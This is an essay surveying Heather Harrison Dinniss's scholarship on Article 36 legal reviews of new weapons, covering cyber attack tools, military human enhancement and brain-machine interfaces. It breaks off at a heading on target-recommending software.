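# Heather Harrison Dinniss on the legal review of cyber tools and autonomous weapons

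## The duty to review new weapons, and Harrison Dinniss's work on it

Heather Harrison Dinniss is an international lawyer at the Swedish Defence University in Stockholm. She studies how international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to new military technology. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 IHL treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires each state party to determine, before it uses a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether that use would be unlawful. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review.

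Harrison Dinniss studied in Wellington, qualified as a barrister and solicitor in New Zealand, and took her doctorate at the London School of Economics with *The Status and Use of Computer Network Attacks in International Humanitarian Law* (2008). She defines a computer network attack as an operation to disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy data, computers or networks. The thesis covers topics from when such an attack amounts to a use of force to the rules on seizing digital property. Little more than a page is about Article 36. The surrounding pages, on the law of weapons generally, rely openly on the work of Christopher Greenwood, her supervisor. Her book *Cyber Warfare and the Laws of War* (2012) covers the same topics.

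She joined the Swedish Defence University in 2011 and is a senior lecturer at its Centre for International and Operational Law. The centre lists cyber warfare, autonomous weapons and the enhancement of soldiers among her interests. It reported in 2017 that she was a legal peer reviewer of Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert group's statement of the international law on cyber operations. She has also sat on advisory groups to the Swedish government on autonomous weapons and on cyber operations, according to the Humanitarian Congress's 2019 profile, *Heather Harrison Dinniss*. Her more recent work includes the Woomera Manual (2024), on the law of military activities in space. The University of Exeter's *Experts mark crucial work to clarify international law governing military activities* lists her, still at the Swedish Defence University, on the panel at the manual's British launch.

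These interests match the areas where Article 36 is hardest to apply. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) brought 75 experts together to discuss weapons review and three areas of emerging technology: cyber technology, artificial intelligence and robotics, and human enhancement. Harrison Dinniss has written on cyber attacks and, with her colleague Jann Kleffner in 2016, on enhancement. The review of cyber weapons has become a model for reviewing later technologies. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), for example, draws on it for guidance on reviewing AI systems.

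### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 is a single sentence that requires a state party studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" breach the Protocol or "any other rule of international law" that applies to that state. The drafters left the main terms undefined, and states and scholars have disagreed about their meaning ever since. Buchan (2026) offers a detailed reading in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*.

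On Buchan's reading, the duty begins as soon as a state studies a weapon, which is the first of the four stages. Study includes research that the state pays a company or a university to do, and a light review is enough while the idea is still exploratory. Development calls for a closer review. Acquisition means getting the weapon from somebody else. The buyer must carry out its own review rather than rely on the legal opinion of the manufacturer or of another state that already has the weapon in service, partly because it may plan to combine the weapon with equipment or tactics that the seller never considered. Adoption is entry into service, and the review at this stage can be short if the earlier ones went well.

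Buchan counts an existing weapon as "new" if it has undergone a material change. For example, a drone that engineers make lighter to save fuel needs no second review, but software that defends a state's own networks does if programmers modify it to pursue the enemy onto the enemy's networks. A change in the state's legal obligations also calls for a fresh review, even if the weapon stays the same.

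A weapon is a means of warfare used in combat that can injure or kill people or damage or destroy objects. Means of warfare is a wider category that also includes the systems, platforms and equipment that armed forces use directly to deliver force in attacks. A method of warfare is a way of using weapons or a tactic for conducting hostilities. For example, high-altitude bombing is a method that uses aircraft and bombs as its means.

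Harrison Dinniss takes her definitions from the commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL. In the commentary, "means" generally refers to weapons and "methods" to how forces use them. Buchan reports that lawyers now tend to separate means from weapons, and to count as a means any equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability but is not a weapon. The two approaches agree about most hardware but can differ on software. Lavender, an Israeli system, marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets for human analysts to check. It delivers no force, but Buchan classes it as a means of warfare because it informs the choice of targets. Buchan excludes software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate.

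Some states decide whether to review a tool by how they classify it. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare in general, so an American lawyer has to ask whether a radar, sensor or program is an integral part of a weapon. Buchan cites a simple example from the Netherlands and Switzerland, which say that a targeting sensor installed in a missile system should be reviewed as part of that system.

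The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a reviewer to approve a weapon with restrictions, as well as to approve or reject it outright. A state may not field a weapon if every use of it would break the law, but if only some uses would, the reviewer has to identify them and attach restrictions. Harrison Dinniss mentions an old example from Greenwood's work. Inflammable bullets came to be accepted as lawful against aircraft, despite what they may do to the crew, but remain unlawful as simple anti-personnel ammunition. A competent review would therefore approve them on the condition that they not be used that way.

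Read literally, though, the same words could require the impossible, since soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully. Harrison Dinniss avoids this by adopting the view of an earlier commentary on the Protocols by Michael Bothe and colleagues. The state must ask whether the weapon's "normal or expected use" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but it need not foresee and analyse every possible misuse. Buchan finds the same limit in the ICRC's commentary, and it is hard to see how a review could work without it. But the result then depends heavily on how the expected use is described, and the state writes that description itself. If an army approves a weapon for destroying vehicles and its troops then routinely fire it at people, calling this misuse becomes less convincing each time it happens. At some point the expected use has changed and the old review no longer covers it.

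The last phrase, on other rules of international law, extends the review beyond IHL. Buchan includes human rights law and environmental law, and gives the example of an AI system that monitors a crowded city for threats, which raises questions about the right to privacy that a specialist in IHL may be unable to answer. Each state applies only the rules that bind it, so two states can review the same weapon honestly and reach different results. A party to the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, has to reject a mine that a state outside the convention might accept with restrictions. The review covers only whether the weapon is legal, not whether it is effective, affordable or ethically acceptable.

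### The tests a reviewer applies

In Buchan's account, once it is clear that Article 36 applies, the reviewer looks first for a rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon, and turns to the general rules if there is none. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, for instance. But Jevglevskaja points out in *International Law and Weapons Review* that most weapons in states' arsenals are not covered by a specific treaty. Reviewers therefore rely mostly on the general rules, which are abstract. Harrison Dinniss repeats Greenwood's useful observation that specific rules usually concentrate on the device and general rules on its effects.

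One of the general rules, in Article 35(2) of the Protocol, prohibits weapons and methods "of a nature to cause superfluous injury" or unnecessary suffering. It goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The International Court of Justice, in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, defined unnecessary suffering as harm greater than what is unavoidable in achieving legitimate military objectives. Harrison Dinniss explains that a state may not use a weapon that causes more suffering than another which offers the same or a similar military advantage. In comparing weapons, she follows Greenwood and also considers their availability and cost, the difficulty of supplying them where they are needed, and the safety of the troops who use them. With so many factors to consider, a state can often defend the weapon that causes more suffering, so the test probably rules out fewer weapons than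 its wording suggests.

Another general rule concerns indiscriminate weapons, which the Court described as "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those in which a soldier has a weapon that can be aimed at a military objective but does not aim it at one. A reviewer asks the narrower question of whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or nobody can limit its effects as IHL requires. The distinction matters because a review of a weapon cannot settle in advance whether a particular attack with it will be indiscriminate. In Buchan's example, a soldier who fires a rifle blindly into a wood after hearing a rustle probably commits an indiscriminate attack, but one who fires after hearing movement, with intelligence that the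 enemy is about to attack from there, probably does not.

The same goes for proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Commanders judge that at the time of the attack. Buchan argues that a reviewer can ask whether the weapon makes these judgements harder to get right and, if so, write conditions into the instructions for its use.

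The most disputed test is the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the preamble to the Hague Convention of 1899 and is now in Article 1(2) of the Protocol. It keeps people under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Harrison Dinniss gives the clause two roles. In the more modest one, which she takes from Greenwood, it rules out the inference that a weapon must be lawful because no treaty mentions it, since the general principles in customary law still apply. But she also treats the clause as a rule that a weapon can violate, writing that a type of computer network attack would contravene it if the results violated the principles of humanity.

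Buchan rejects the stronger view because state practice does not support it, and regards the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States told a meeting on autonomous weapons in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) explains that the ICRC, by contrast, wants reviewers to consider the clause whenever no treaty covers the weapon. For most weapons the disagreement changes little, because the other general rules apply anyway. It matters for a weapon that passes every other test but that much of the public still finds abhorrent, and opponents of machines that select human targets think those machines fit that description.

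### Who reviews, and who checks

Additional Protocol I had 174 parties when Jevglevskaja wrote. The 22 states outside it included India, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States. Article 36 binds these states only if it is also customary law, the unwritten law that arises from the general practice of states and applies to all of them. Jevglevskaja concludes that customary law contains no duty to review new weapons, and the United States takes the same position. Buchan thinks the case for a customary duty is weak while so few parties seem to comply with Article 36.

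The United States nevertheless reviews its weapons under Defense Department policy. Israel does too, and has called legal review the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. That is a sensible reason for any government to review its weapons, because the bans on indiscriminate weapons and unnecessary suffering are customary law and also bind states outside the Protocol. A state that never examines its weapons cannot know whether it is complying. Buchan and the ICRC also derive a duty of review from the general obligation to respect and ensure respect for IHL, in the first article of the Geneva Conventions. Even on Buchan's account, this duty is narrower than Article 36, because it applies only before a weapon enters service and covers only compliance with IHL.

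Membership of the Protocol is a poor guide to which states carry out reviews. In 2006 the ICRC knew of nine states with a review procedure. SIPRI (2017) also described nine, including Sweden and the United States, though the two lists differ slightly. Buchan's figure for 2026, fewer than twenty, comes from the 2019 article in The Strategist, so it is not evidence about later years. Jevglevskaja counted at least twenty, including four added after interviews with the officials responsible. For several others, such as Russia and Italy, the evidence is the state's own assertion at a diplomatic meeting. The twenty include the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol, leaving about eighteen of the 174 parties, or roughly one in ten. Some of the other parties may rely on reviews by other states, but in the ICRC's view that does not fulfil the duty.

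Nobody outside the state checks the results of a weapons review. Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so a standing committee or a single official can conduct the review, and governments usually classify the findings. Harrison Dinniss called these assessments largely a matter of trust. States have been more willing to discuss their methods than their conclusions. In autumn 2015 the British defence ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre held what it described as the first international forum on weapons review, where fourteen states compared their methods, partly in open sessions with academics and industry. UK DCDC's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), the centre's account of the forum, states that national security concerns will always restrict any trend towards openness.

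## Reviewing cyber tools, 2008 to 2012

Harrison Dinniss devotes a few lines to Article 36 in the ninth chapter of her thesis, near the end of a longer argument about how the law of weapons applies to computer network attacks. *Means and methods of warfare*, the corresponding chapter of her 2012 book, keeps the same order. The account below is based on the thesis, which predates the 2010 discovery of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility.

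### Code that spreads and code that destroys

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening a file. Harrison Dinniss regards a worm in itself as usually a method of warfare, because it is used to distribute other code or swamp networks with traffic. Code written to damage a computer directly, such as a program that destroys hard drives, fits the definition of a weapon much better. She classes such code with the sabotaged Canadian control software that reportedly caused a huge explosion on a Soviet gas pipeline.

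Many attacks do both. The Storm worm, which appeared in January 2007, stole email addresses and sent itself to them. It also opened a hidden way back into each infected machine, added the machine to a remotely controlled network, and carried a tool for flooding other computers with traffic. Harrison Dinniss calls these blended attacks and does not need to put them in one category, since Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods alike. The distinction still helps a reviewer, because the code that spreads the attack determines which computers it reaches, while the payload, the code that does the damage, determines what happens to them. The distinction matters more in the United States, which does not review methods in general.

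### Single-use attacks and the matter of trust

Harrison Dinniss writes that the duty of legal review "undoubtedly" applies to new techniques of computer network attack, and that states must assess each type of attack as they develop it. She expects these reviews to remain "largely a matter of trust" because many attacks work only once. After the first use, defenders can patch the flaw that let the attacker in, close the port or update their antivirus software. She argues that international scrutiny of a technique would have the same effect, making it useless before anyone had used it.

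This is a good argument against international inspection. An inspector can learn a missile's range and explosive power without making it less able to fly, but anyone who learns of a secret software flaw can warn the maker, and an update may then be enough to defend against it. Single use is an extra reason for a system that already relied on trust, since states had turned down international inspection long before they worried about software. During the drafting of the Protocol, some states proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), published at the US military academy at West Point.

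A cyber attack's being usable only once is no reason for a state to skip its own confidential review. The people who wrote the attack and those who will launch it already know the flaw it exploits, so telling a lawyer with the same security clearance adds very little risk. If anything, single use makes the internal review more important, because the operators may have no chance to correct the attack and try again if it goes wrong.

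The argument also allows some outside scrutiny. A state could explain how it limits the spread of its malware, or what tests it runs before release, without revealing how the malware gets in. It could also publish a review after the attack, once the victim has seen the technique, though it would then have to admit responsibility. The Lieber Institute article recommends that states build confidence by being open about how they carry out reviews, even where they cannot reveal the results.

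### Code that cannot tell civilian from military

Harrison Dinniss found no specific prohibition on computer network attacks in 2008, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* reports none on cyber weapons in 2025. She did find one set of rules that might incidentally cover some code. Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts booby-traps, which it defines as devices or materials made to kill or injure that go off unexpectedly when someone does something apparently safe. Her example is a file rigged so that opening it causes a power surge that makes the monitor explode. The rules would apply only if the explosion was certain to injure someone, and they would not cover a trap that only wipes data. She concedes that much depends on the equipment, since a plasma screen would melt instead.

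The rule against unnecessary suffering had little direct application because code at the time could act only on a person's surroundings, not on the body. That is no longer quite true. *Scenario 10*, part of an online legal toolkit that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE) helps to maintain, cites an example from Tallinn Manual 2.0 in which an attacker takes control of someone's pacemaker, then stops and restarts the heart several times before killing the victim.

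The ban on indiscriminate weapons matters far more for code. Harrison Dinniss argues that a computer network attack that cannot distinguish between civilian and military networks is inherently indiscriminate, and that its use in armed conflict is unlawful where it causes physical injury or destruction. She requires physical harm because the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence", and she rejects the lawyer Knut Dörmann's view that merely disabling an object can be enough. But she argues that if an operation supports the use of physical force, the attacker must still confine it to military objectives, even if the operation itself breaks nothing.

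Slammer, a worm released in January 2003, illustrates both halves of her rule. It generated addresses at random and infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts, at least 75,000 machines, in ten minutes. Nobody could have aimed it at a military objective, so it clearly fails the first half. But it did its harm by flooding networks with traffic, which is not physical destruction if the machines survive intact. In that case, using such a worm in war would not be unlawful on this ground. The same worm would be plainly unlawful if it carried a payload that rewrote the pressure controls of oil pipelines.

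This result is uncomfortable because the code is equally poorly targeted in both cases. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities*, argues more generally that a cyber capability may do more harm than traditional weapons and still escape review, because its effects do not amount to an "attack" as lawyers usually define it. Some writers set the threshold a little lower. Boothby (2013), in *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, counts it as damage if a water plant or refinery needs repairs before it can restart, but excludes a temporary shutdown that only causes inconvenience. On that view, a worm like Slammer would be unlawful if it could be expected to leave civilian plants in need of repair, but not if it only slowed the internet for an afternoon.

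Malware built for one target is at the other extreme. Harrison Dinniss noted that a programmer could restrict a virus to chosen ranges of internet addresses, and that the ranges used by American military and intelligence agencies were public. *Scenario 10* describes a harder case resembling Stuxnet. A state writes malware that copies itself through any network it can reach and checks each machine for a particular industrial controller, which several armed forces use to maintain their equipment. If the malware finds the controller, it alters the maintenance process so that the machines wreck the equipment they are supposed to service. Otherwise, it tries to spread further and then shuts itself down on that machine. Every infected computer, civilian or military, slows down briefly.

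CCDCOE concludes that this malware can be directed at a military objective, so the remaining question is whether its effects on everyone else can be limited. The malware is inherently indiscriminate if its spread would inevitably do serious damage in civilian networks, but not if those effects are no worse than annoyance, which falls below the threshold of an attack. A reviewer should also ask how likely the controller is to be used in a civilian system, and whether the code has a working "kill switch" that stops it from spreading.

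This malware is less clearly lawful under Harrison Dinniss's text. In her chapter on targeting, she writes that worms and viruses breach the Protocol if their payload is harmful enough to count as an attack, because they spread without discriminating between civilian and military computers. Read literally, that rules out any self-spreading code with a destructive payload, however precisely the payload is targeted, and so rules out Stuxnet. The toolkit's test is where the damage falls, not where the code travels, which seems the better reading of a rule about striking civilians and civilian objects. But this test is hard to apply, because the reviewer has to know what is on other people's networks. Boothby adds that even code that stays on one computer can be indiscriminate if its nature is to harm the civilians who depend on that computer.

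### When a cyber option rules out a bomb

Harrison Dinniss thought one of the most interesting questions was how access to cyber attacks would affect the legality of other weapons. She pointed out that an attacker who can turn off an electrical grid for as long as necessary has no need to bomb it. The damage from bombing then becomes "unnecessary", and a more destructive method that used to be lawful may become unlawful.

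Harrison Dinniss expects practical factors such as cost and availability mostly to favour the cyber option, but a commander may want to save an attack that will work only once and is likely to be needed again. She compares this with the Gulf War of 1990–91, when the United States did not always use precision-guided munitions where civilians were at risk, partly because supplies were limited. Greenwood called that a broad but "not untenable" reading of the duty to take feasible precautions. She thinks the case for holding a weapon back is stronger if the commander has a definite later attack in mind.

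Knock-on effects are another difficulty. American officials may have dropped a planned attack on Iraq's financial computers because the banking network was connected to one in Europe, according to a report she cites. Iraq's air defence network was reportedly linked to the communications network of its oil pipelines. Bombing has knock-on effects too, as when strikes on power supplies in Iraq and Yugoslavia cut off water. But an attacker who cannot map the target's connections cannot be confident that a cyber attack would be less harmful. The law does not oblige a state to buy or develop a cyber capability, only to consider using one it already has.

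With those qualifications her point is sound, but it mostly concerns the commander, not the Article 36 reviewer. The ability to switch off one grid can make a particular bombing raid unlawful, chiefly under the separate duty to choose means and methods that spare civilians where feasible, but it does not make the bomb unlawful in every use. Biller and Schmitt (2019), in *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods*, reach the same conclusion using the example of a civilian radio station that transmits coded messages to enemy forces. If an available cyber operation would silence the station as effectively as a missile that would kill civilians, the attacker must use the cyber operation. A review can help by recording what a tool does and how far its effects reach, so that the commander knows the alternative exists.

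### Whether code is a weapon at all

Tallinn Manual 2.0, which Michael Schmitt edited, classes software as a cyber weapon if it is used or designed to cause injury or damage. Schmitt and Jeffrey Biller, who was a US Air Force lawyer, argue that code cannot be a weapon or a means of warfare, even if its consequences are destructive.

Biller and Schmitt argue that accepted weapons, from clubs and bullets to radiation, poison gas and germs, all have a direct "terminal effect", meaning that the weapon itself does the harm and needs no further action by anything else. They reject the transfer of energy as the common feature because germs and some chemicals do not work that way, and immediate injury because radiation may take years to cause illness. Code is different because it consists of instructions, and the harm happens only when the target system carries them out. Stuxnet sent instructions,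 and the Iranian control system then spun its own centrifuges too fast. They compare this to an air traffic controller who tells a pilot in bad weather that the aircraft is at 2,000 feet when it is at 500. The controller is responsible for the crash, but nobody would call the message a weapon.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a pilot can doubt what the controller says, while an industrial machine executes any valid command it receives. The Taser, which they list as an accepted weapon, is also awkward for their argument. It overwhelms the body's own electrical signals so that the victim's muscles contract, which comes close to making the target produce part of the effect. Boothby instead starts from the consequences, and counts a cyber tool as a weapon if somebody designs, intends or uses it to kill, injure, damage or destroy, however many steps lie between the tool and the harm.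 That seems closer to the purpose of a review, which is to identify unlawful harm before anyone causes it. CCDCOE's *Scenario 22* also considers whether cyber capabilities can ever be weapons or are always methods.

Biller and Schmitt are more persuasive about the practical burden. Operators tailor much of their code to a single target, have to alter it before they can use it again, and sometimes write it during the operation. If every piece of code counted as a weapon, lawyers would face an enormous number of formal reviews. But Biller and Schmitt admit that operational pressure does not release a state from its legal obligations.

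They accept that cyber operations can be methods of warfare, which parties to the Protocol must still review. In their view, that review covers the expected use of a category of tactics rather than each program. One such tactic is the weaponised honeypot, a decoy system that infects the computer of anyone who breaks into it. A reviewer could approve honeypots in general, but the commander would have to consider whether a particular one was likely to harm civilians.

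In practice this is fairly close to the position of Harrison Dinniss, who also calls a worm a method and asks for a review of each type of attack. But states would have no duty to examine the individual program. A review of self-spreading malware as a general tactic would not show whether a kill switch works or whether the malware recognises its target correctly, because both depend on the code. Biller and Schmitt do not think customary law requires any state to review methods, so states outside the Protocol would do so only as a matter of policy. The United States already reviews types of cyber operations on that basis.

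### Altered code and the positions of states

Anyone who reviews individual programs has to decide when an altered program counts as new. Jevglevskaja considers this one of the most pressing questions for cyber reviews. The usual answer, which *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* takes from Tallinn Manual 2.0, is to require a new review for "significant changes" but not for "minor changes" that leave the program's operational effects the same. According to the article, this boundary is difficult to draw in practice.

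A test based on effects settles some cases. Part of the Storm worm's control system changed every few minutes to avoid detection, and it would be absurd to ask for a legal opinion each time. But replacing a fixed list of military addresses with a random number generator might take only a few lines, and would make targeted code indiscriminate, like Slammer. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the code needs a new review. Effects can also change while the code stays the same, for example if civilian factories start to use the controller that the malware targets. A reviewer who approved the malware on the assumption that only armed forces had that controller would need to review it again.

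Formal review procedures may be too slow for cyber tools. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command would be enough. Germany took a similar view in a 2021 position paper, which appears in CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*. It said that cyber tools usually exploit weaknesses specific to one target, so their development will often coincide with the planning of a concrete operation. The legal review and the duty to take precautions in attack remain separate requirements but may overlap in substance. This approach is realistic but carries a risk, because a lawyer who reviews a tool while an operation is being planned works to the commander's timetable and has less room to reject the tool than one who reviews it a year earlier.

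The other statements collected by CCDCOE date from 2012 to 2024 and differ mainly in scope. The United States said in 2012 that it evaluates new weapons, including those with a cyber capability, and then reviews each specific operation. Australia and Canada accept that the duty to review weapons can apply to some cyber capabilities, but not all. Costa Rica took the broadest view in 2023, when it described the duty as customary law that binds every state and gave ransomware intended for use in armed conflict as an example of what states must review.

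More recent material supports the duty but does not make it much more precise. In December 2025, *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* reported a positive trend in state practice and recommended the German model for AI systems as well. It also noted that reviews do not include cyber tools meant for use below the threshold of armed conflict. In Pakistan, which is not a party to the Protocol, the policy institute IPRI (2025) urged states to set up a review process for cyber weapons, based on Article 36, that would cover risks to civilians before deployment.

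By early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had published their own positions on international law in cyberspace, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which draws on a survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu. Belgium published its position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026. The allies agree that an operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction, which is close to the limit Harrison Dinniss set in 2008. They have not settled whether data alone can be the object of an attack. ComplexDiscovery does not list weapons review among the points of agreement, and Kasper and Veersalu caution that a state's silence on an issue does not mean it agrees.

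## Enhanced soldiers, machine interfaces and the scope of review

A cyber tool runs on a computer, so a reviewer can examine it separately from the people who use it. This is harder with a drug a soldier takes or a device implanted in the skull. In *Soldier 2.0*, Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner (2016) consider how the law applies to military human enhancement. They define this as giving a person an ability beyond the normal human range, or beyond that person's own unaided range, through something inside the body or so closely attached that it has a similar effect. They discuss drugs, prosthetics and brain-machine interfaces, which pick up brain signals through electrodes and turn them into commands for a computer. They exclude genetic enhancement as too speculative.

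### The soldier is not the weapon

Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner decide whether a technology needs a review by asking whether it is a weapon, a means or a method of warfare. In 2008 Harrison Dinniss followed the ICRC commentary on these terms, but the 2016 article uses a wider definition of means, which includes equipment "used directly to deliver force". The wider definition matters because most enhancements cannot hurt anybody on their own.

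The article was partly a reply to a suggestion that enhanced soldiers might be weapons. Nextgov's *Could human enhancement turn soldiers into weapons that violate international law?* (2013) asked whether enhancements need a weapons review even though they typically affect only the person who receives them. Patrick Lin, Maxwell Mehlman and Keith Abney went further in a report the same year, which Moulin summarises in *No More Humans?*. They argued that autonomous robots are clearly weapons and that a cyborg is part human and part machine, so anyone who says that robots are weapons and humans are not must find the point at which a person becomes a weapon. They thought it simpler to say that humans are weapons too.

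Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner reject the view that an enhanced soldier is a weapon. In their view, a weapon is an offensive capability that somebody can apply to a target, and the person is not that capability. A reviewer can therefore look for the part of the equipment that does the harm, without having to decide when a human becomes a robot. This seems the better answer, if only because counting soldiers as weapons would require a state to carry out weapons reviews of its recruits. But they limit their conclusion to the technology of the time, and accept that later developments may make it harder to separate the person from the equipment.

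Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner describe an experiment in which a University of Washington researcher moved a colleague's hand from across the campus by sending commands over the internet to a device that acted on the colleague's brain. The same technique could in principle make a soldier pull a trigger. They discuss this possibility only in relation to criminal responsibility, since a soldier whose finger somebody else moves may not have intended to fire. Luke Chircop and Rain Liivoja, whose 2018 article Moulin also summarises, would call a soldier a weapon if technology erased the soldier's free will and left "a mere automaton". Even then, a reviewer who followed Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner could examine the device that controls the finger without classifying the soldier as a weapon.

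### From drugs to armed drones

The easiest case is a drug a state gives to its own troops. American and French forces have approved modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that keeps healthy people awake and helps them concentrate. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner say such a drug is not a weapon, because it does not itself injure the enemy or damage anything.

A prosthetic arm is a weapon if it can fire a munition or works as a stun gun. The article reports that armed forces were investigating prosthetics that only improve a soldier's aim, but it does not classify them. Such a device delivers no force, but it is more closely involved in firing the shot than a pill is. Whether it counts as a means of warfare depends on how strictly one reads "directly".

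A brain interface that a soldier uses to operate armed drones is a means of warfare because it is part of a weapon system used for attack. The drone causes the harm, but it attacks only on a command sent through the interface. By this reasoning, the same interface would need no review if it controlled only an unarmed cargo robot.

Finally, an enhancement can be a method of warfare if its use is an integral part of offensive activities at the strategic and tactical levels. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner give no example, but their wording could cover use of the drug. If an army planned its assaults around troops who could fight for three days without sleep, using the drug would be part of how it attacks. The state would then have to review the practice, even though the pill itself is not a weapon. That review would include whether soldiers in that condition can still tell a civilian from a combatant.

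### Whether the operator belongs to the weapon system

In the drone example, Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner treat the interface as part of the weapon system but do not say the same of the soldier. Chircop and Liivoja include the soldier too if the electrodes are implanted, because the soldier and the interface are then difficult to separate. Koecke (2025) agrees in *Merging man and machine*, arguing that an enemy who captures a rifle can fire it at once, but an enemy who captures a vehicle controlled through a neural implant cannot use it in the same way without the operator's brain. Koecke concludes that the operator becomes a means of warfare while keeping the legal status of a combatant.

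The comparison shows how much the system depends on one person, but it is weak evidence that the person is equipment. A rifle with a fingerprint lock would be just as useless to the enemy, and nobody would call its owner a means of warfare. Koecke also relies on Michael Schmitt's definition of a weapon system, which includes "personnel". That definition would also cover the crew of any tank, so it cannot show that brain interfaces are special.

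There is a real problem behind the argument, though, which Liivoja (2019) puts in more practical terms in *Human Enhancement Technologies and the Law in War and Peace*. A traditional review assesses a weapon in the abstract, as a device with known characteristics. If a brain interface controls the weapon, the weapon's performance varies with the user's brain. Liivoja asks whether it would be enough to assess one weapon connected to one soldier, or whether the state would need to test a representative sample of users. Testing a sample seems necessary for any interface whose accuracy differs much between people. But a state can do this while still regarding the users as people, so this part of the disagreement probably matters less than it first seems.

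Weapons that an enemy might build against enhanced soldiers also need a review, and separating the person from the technology has larger consequences there. Suppose a state develops a device to overload implanted brain chips, and the overload causes brain damage. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner note that the rule against unnecessary suffering permits worse injuries from weapons aimed at equipment. For example, a shell that destroys a tank may cause its crew terrible suffering, but the military advantage of destroying the tank means that their suffering is not "unnecessary". If the chip is equipment in the same sense, the brain damage might be incidental. They are wary of this argument, and cite Boothby's point about blinding lasers that a state can hardly say a weapon was not designed to blind people if it will necessarily do so in the circumstances for which the state bought it. Still, they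 think the injury might be lawful if overloading the chips were the only way to counter the threat.

They also ask what happens if soldiers use such a weapon on an unenhanced person, who then suffers more than necessary. In their view, the reviewer should judge the weapon by its intended design and normal effects, so its occasional use on the wrong person would not make it unlawful. This restates the "normal or expected use" standard from the 2008 thesis and has the same weakness. If enhanced and ordinary soldiers fight side by side and look alike, hitting ordinary soldiers is part of the expected use. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, add that medical personnel and wounded soldiers might have the same implants, and that an electromagnetic pulse could disable hundreds of them at once.

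### Machines that read or filter what a soldier perceives

Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner are fairly optimistic about what enhancement could do for civilians. They cite an estimate that the flow of data across the American armed forces grew by 1,600% in the decade after the September 2001 attacks. More data can make targeting more accurate, but people can absorb only so much of it. Officials found that information overload was an underlying cause of an attack in which American helicopters killed 23 Afghan civilians. The US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were developing a possible remedy, a display that monitors a soldier's brain activity and flags threats that the brain has registered but the soldier has not consciously noticed.

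If these displays work, they change what counts as a feasible precaution. As with cyber attacks, a state that has the technology must use it when feasible, though most states see no duty to acquire it. The technology makes the rules on distinction and proportionality easier to follow without changing them.

They mention the opposite possibility, that an enhancement may "filter" what a soldier perceives, when they discuss criminal responsibility. Many war crimes require the accused to have known certain facts, such as that a person was wounded and out of the fight, so a court would have to consider what the device allowed the soldier to see. They do not apply this point to weapons review, but it seems relevant there too. A display that hides irrelevant objects to avoid overloading the soldier could also hide a child, which a review should discover before the device is used.

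Koecke distinguishes two kinds of interface that a reviewer should treat differently. With an active interface, the soldier looks for a target through an armed vehicle's camera and fires by imagining that they press a button. With a reactive interface, the soldier watches images from the vehicle in rapid succession, and the computer fires as soon as it detects the brain's response to a target. That response comes about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the image appears, before the soldier is aware of having seen anything. In a 2017 study that Koecke cites, participants had to pick out people carrying guns and spare those without them, and the median error rate was between 5% and 12% depending on the set-up. Koecke considers reactive interfaces unlawful because the soldier cannot consciously foresee or control whether a command to fire will go out.

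The American display only warned the soldier, who still had to decide. Lubell and Al-Khateeb doubt that leaving the decision to the soldier is always an effective safeguard. They imagine an AI system that analyses what a soldier sees and sends an alert straight to the brain, as if a comrade had shouted a warning. Because the alert is meant to speed up the soldier's reaction, it is unrealistic to expect the soldier to question it, and the soldier may not even be able to tell it from their own thoughts. Weapons normally carry out a human intention, but this system can also shape that intention. Lubell and Al-Khateeb therefore suggest that the reliability of the alerts may need a weapons review, whereas an interface that only monitors a soldier's health would not.

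Harrison Dinniss returned to enhancement in a chapter of Boothby's *New Technologies and the Law in War and Peace* (published 2018, copyright 2019). The chapter has sections on "Humans, Property and Weapons" and on new human rights for an age of enhancement. In his review, Liivoja says the chapter draws on her earlier work, and he reports no change in her view of what needs a legal review. He disagrees with her on two points, both about the medical treatment of prisoners of war. He also says she thinks lawyers should analyse the existing rules before assuming that new technology needs new ones. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner also republished their 2016 article as a book chapter.

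### Software that recommends targets

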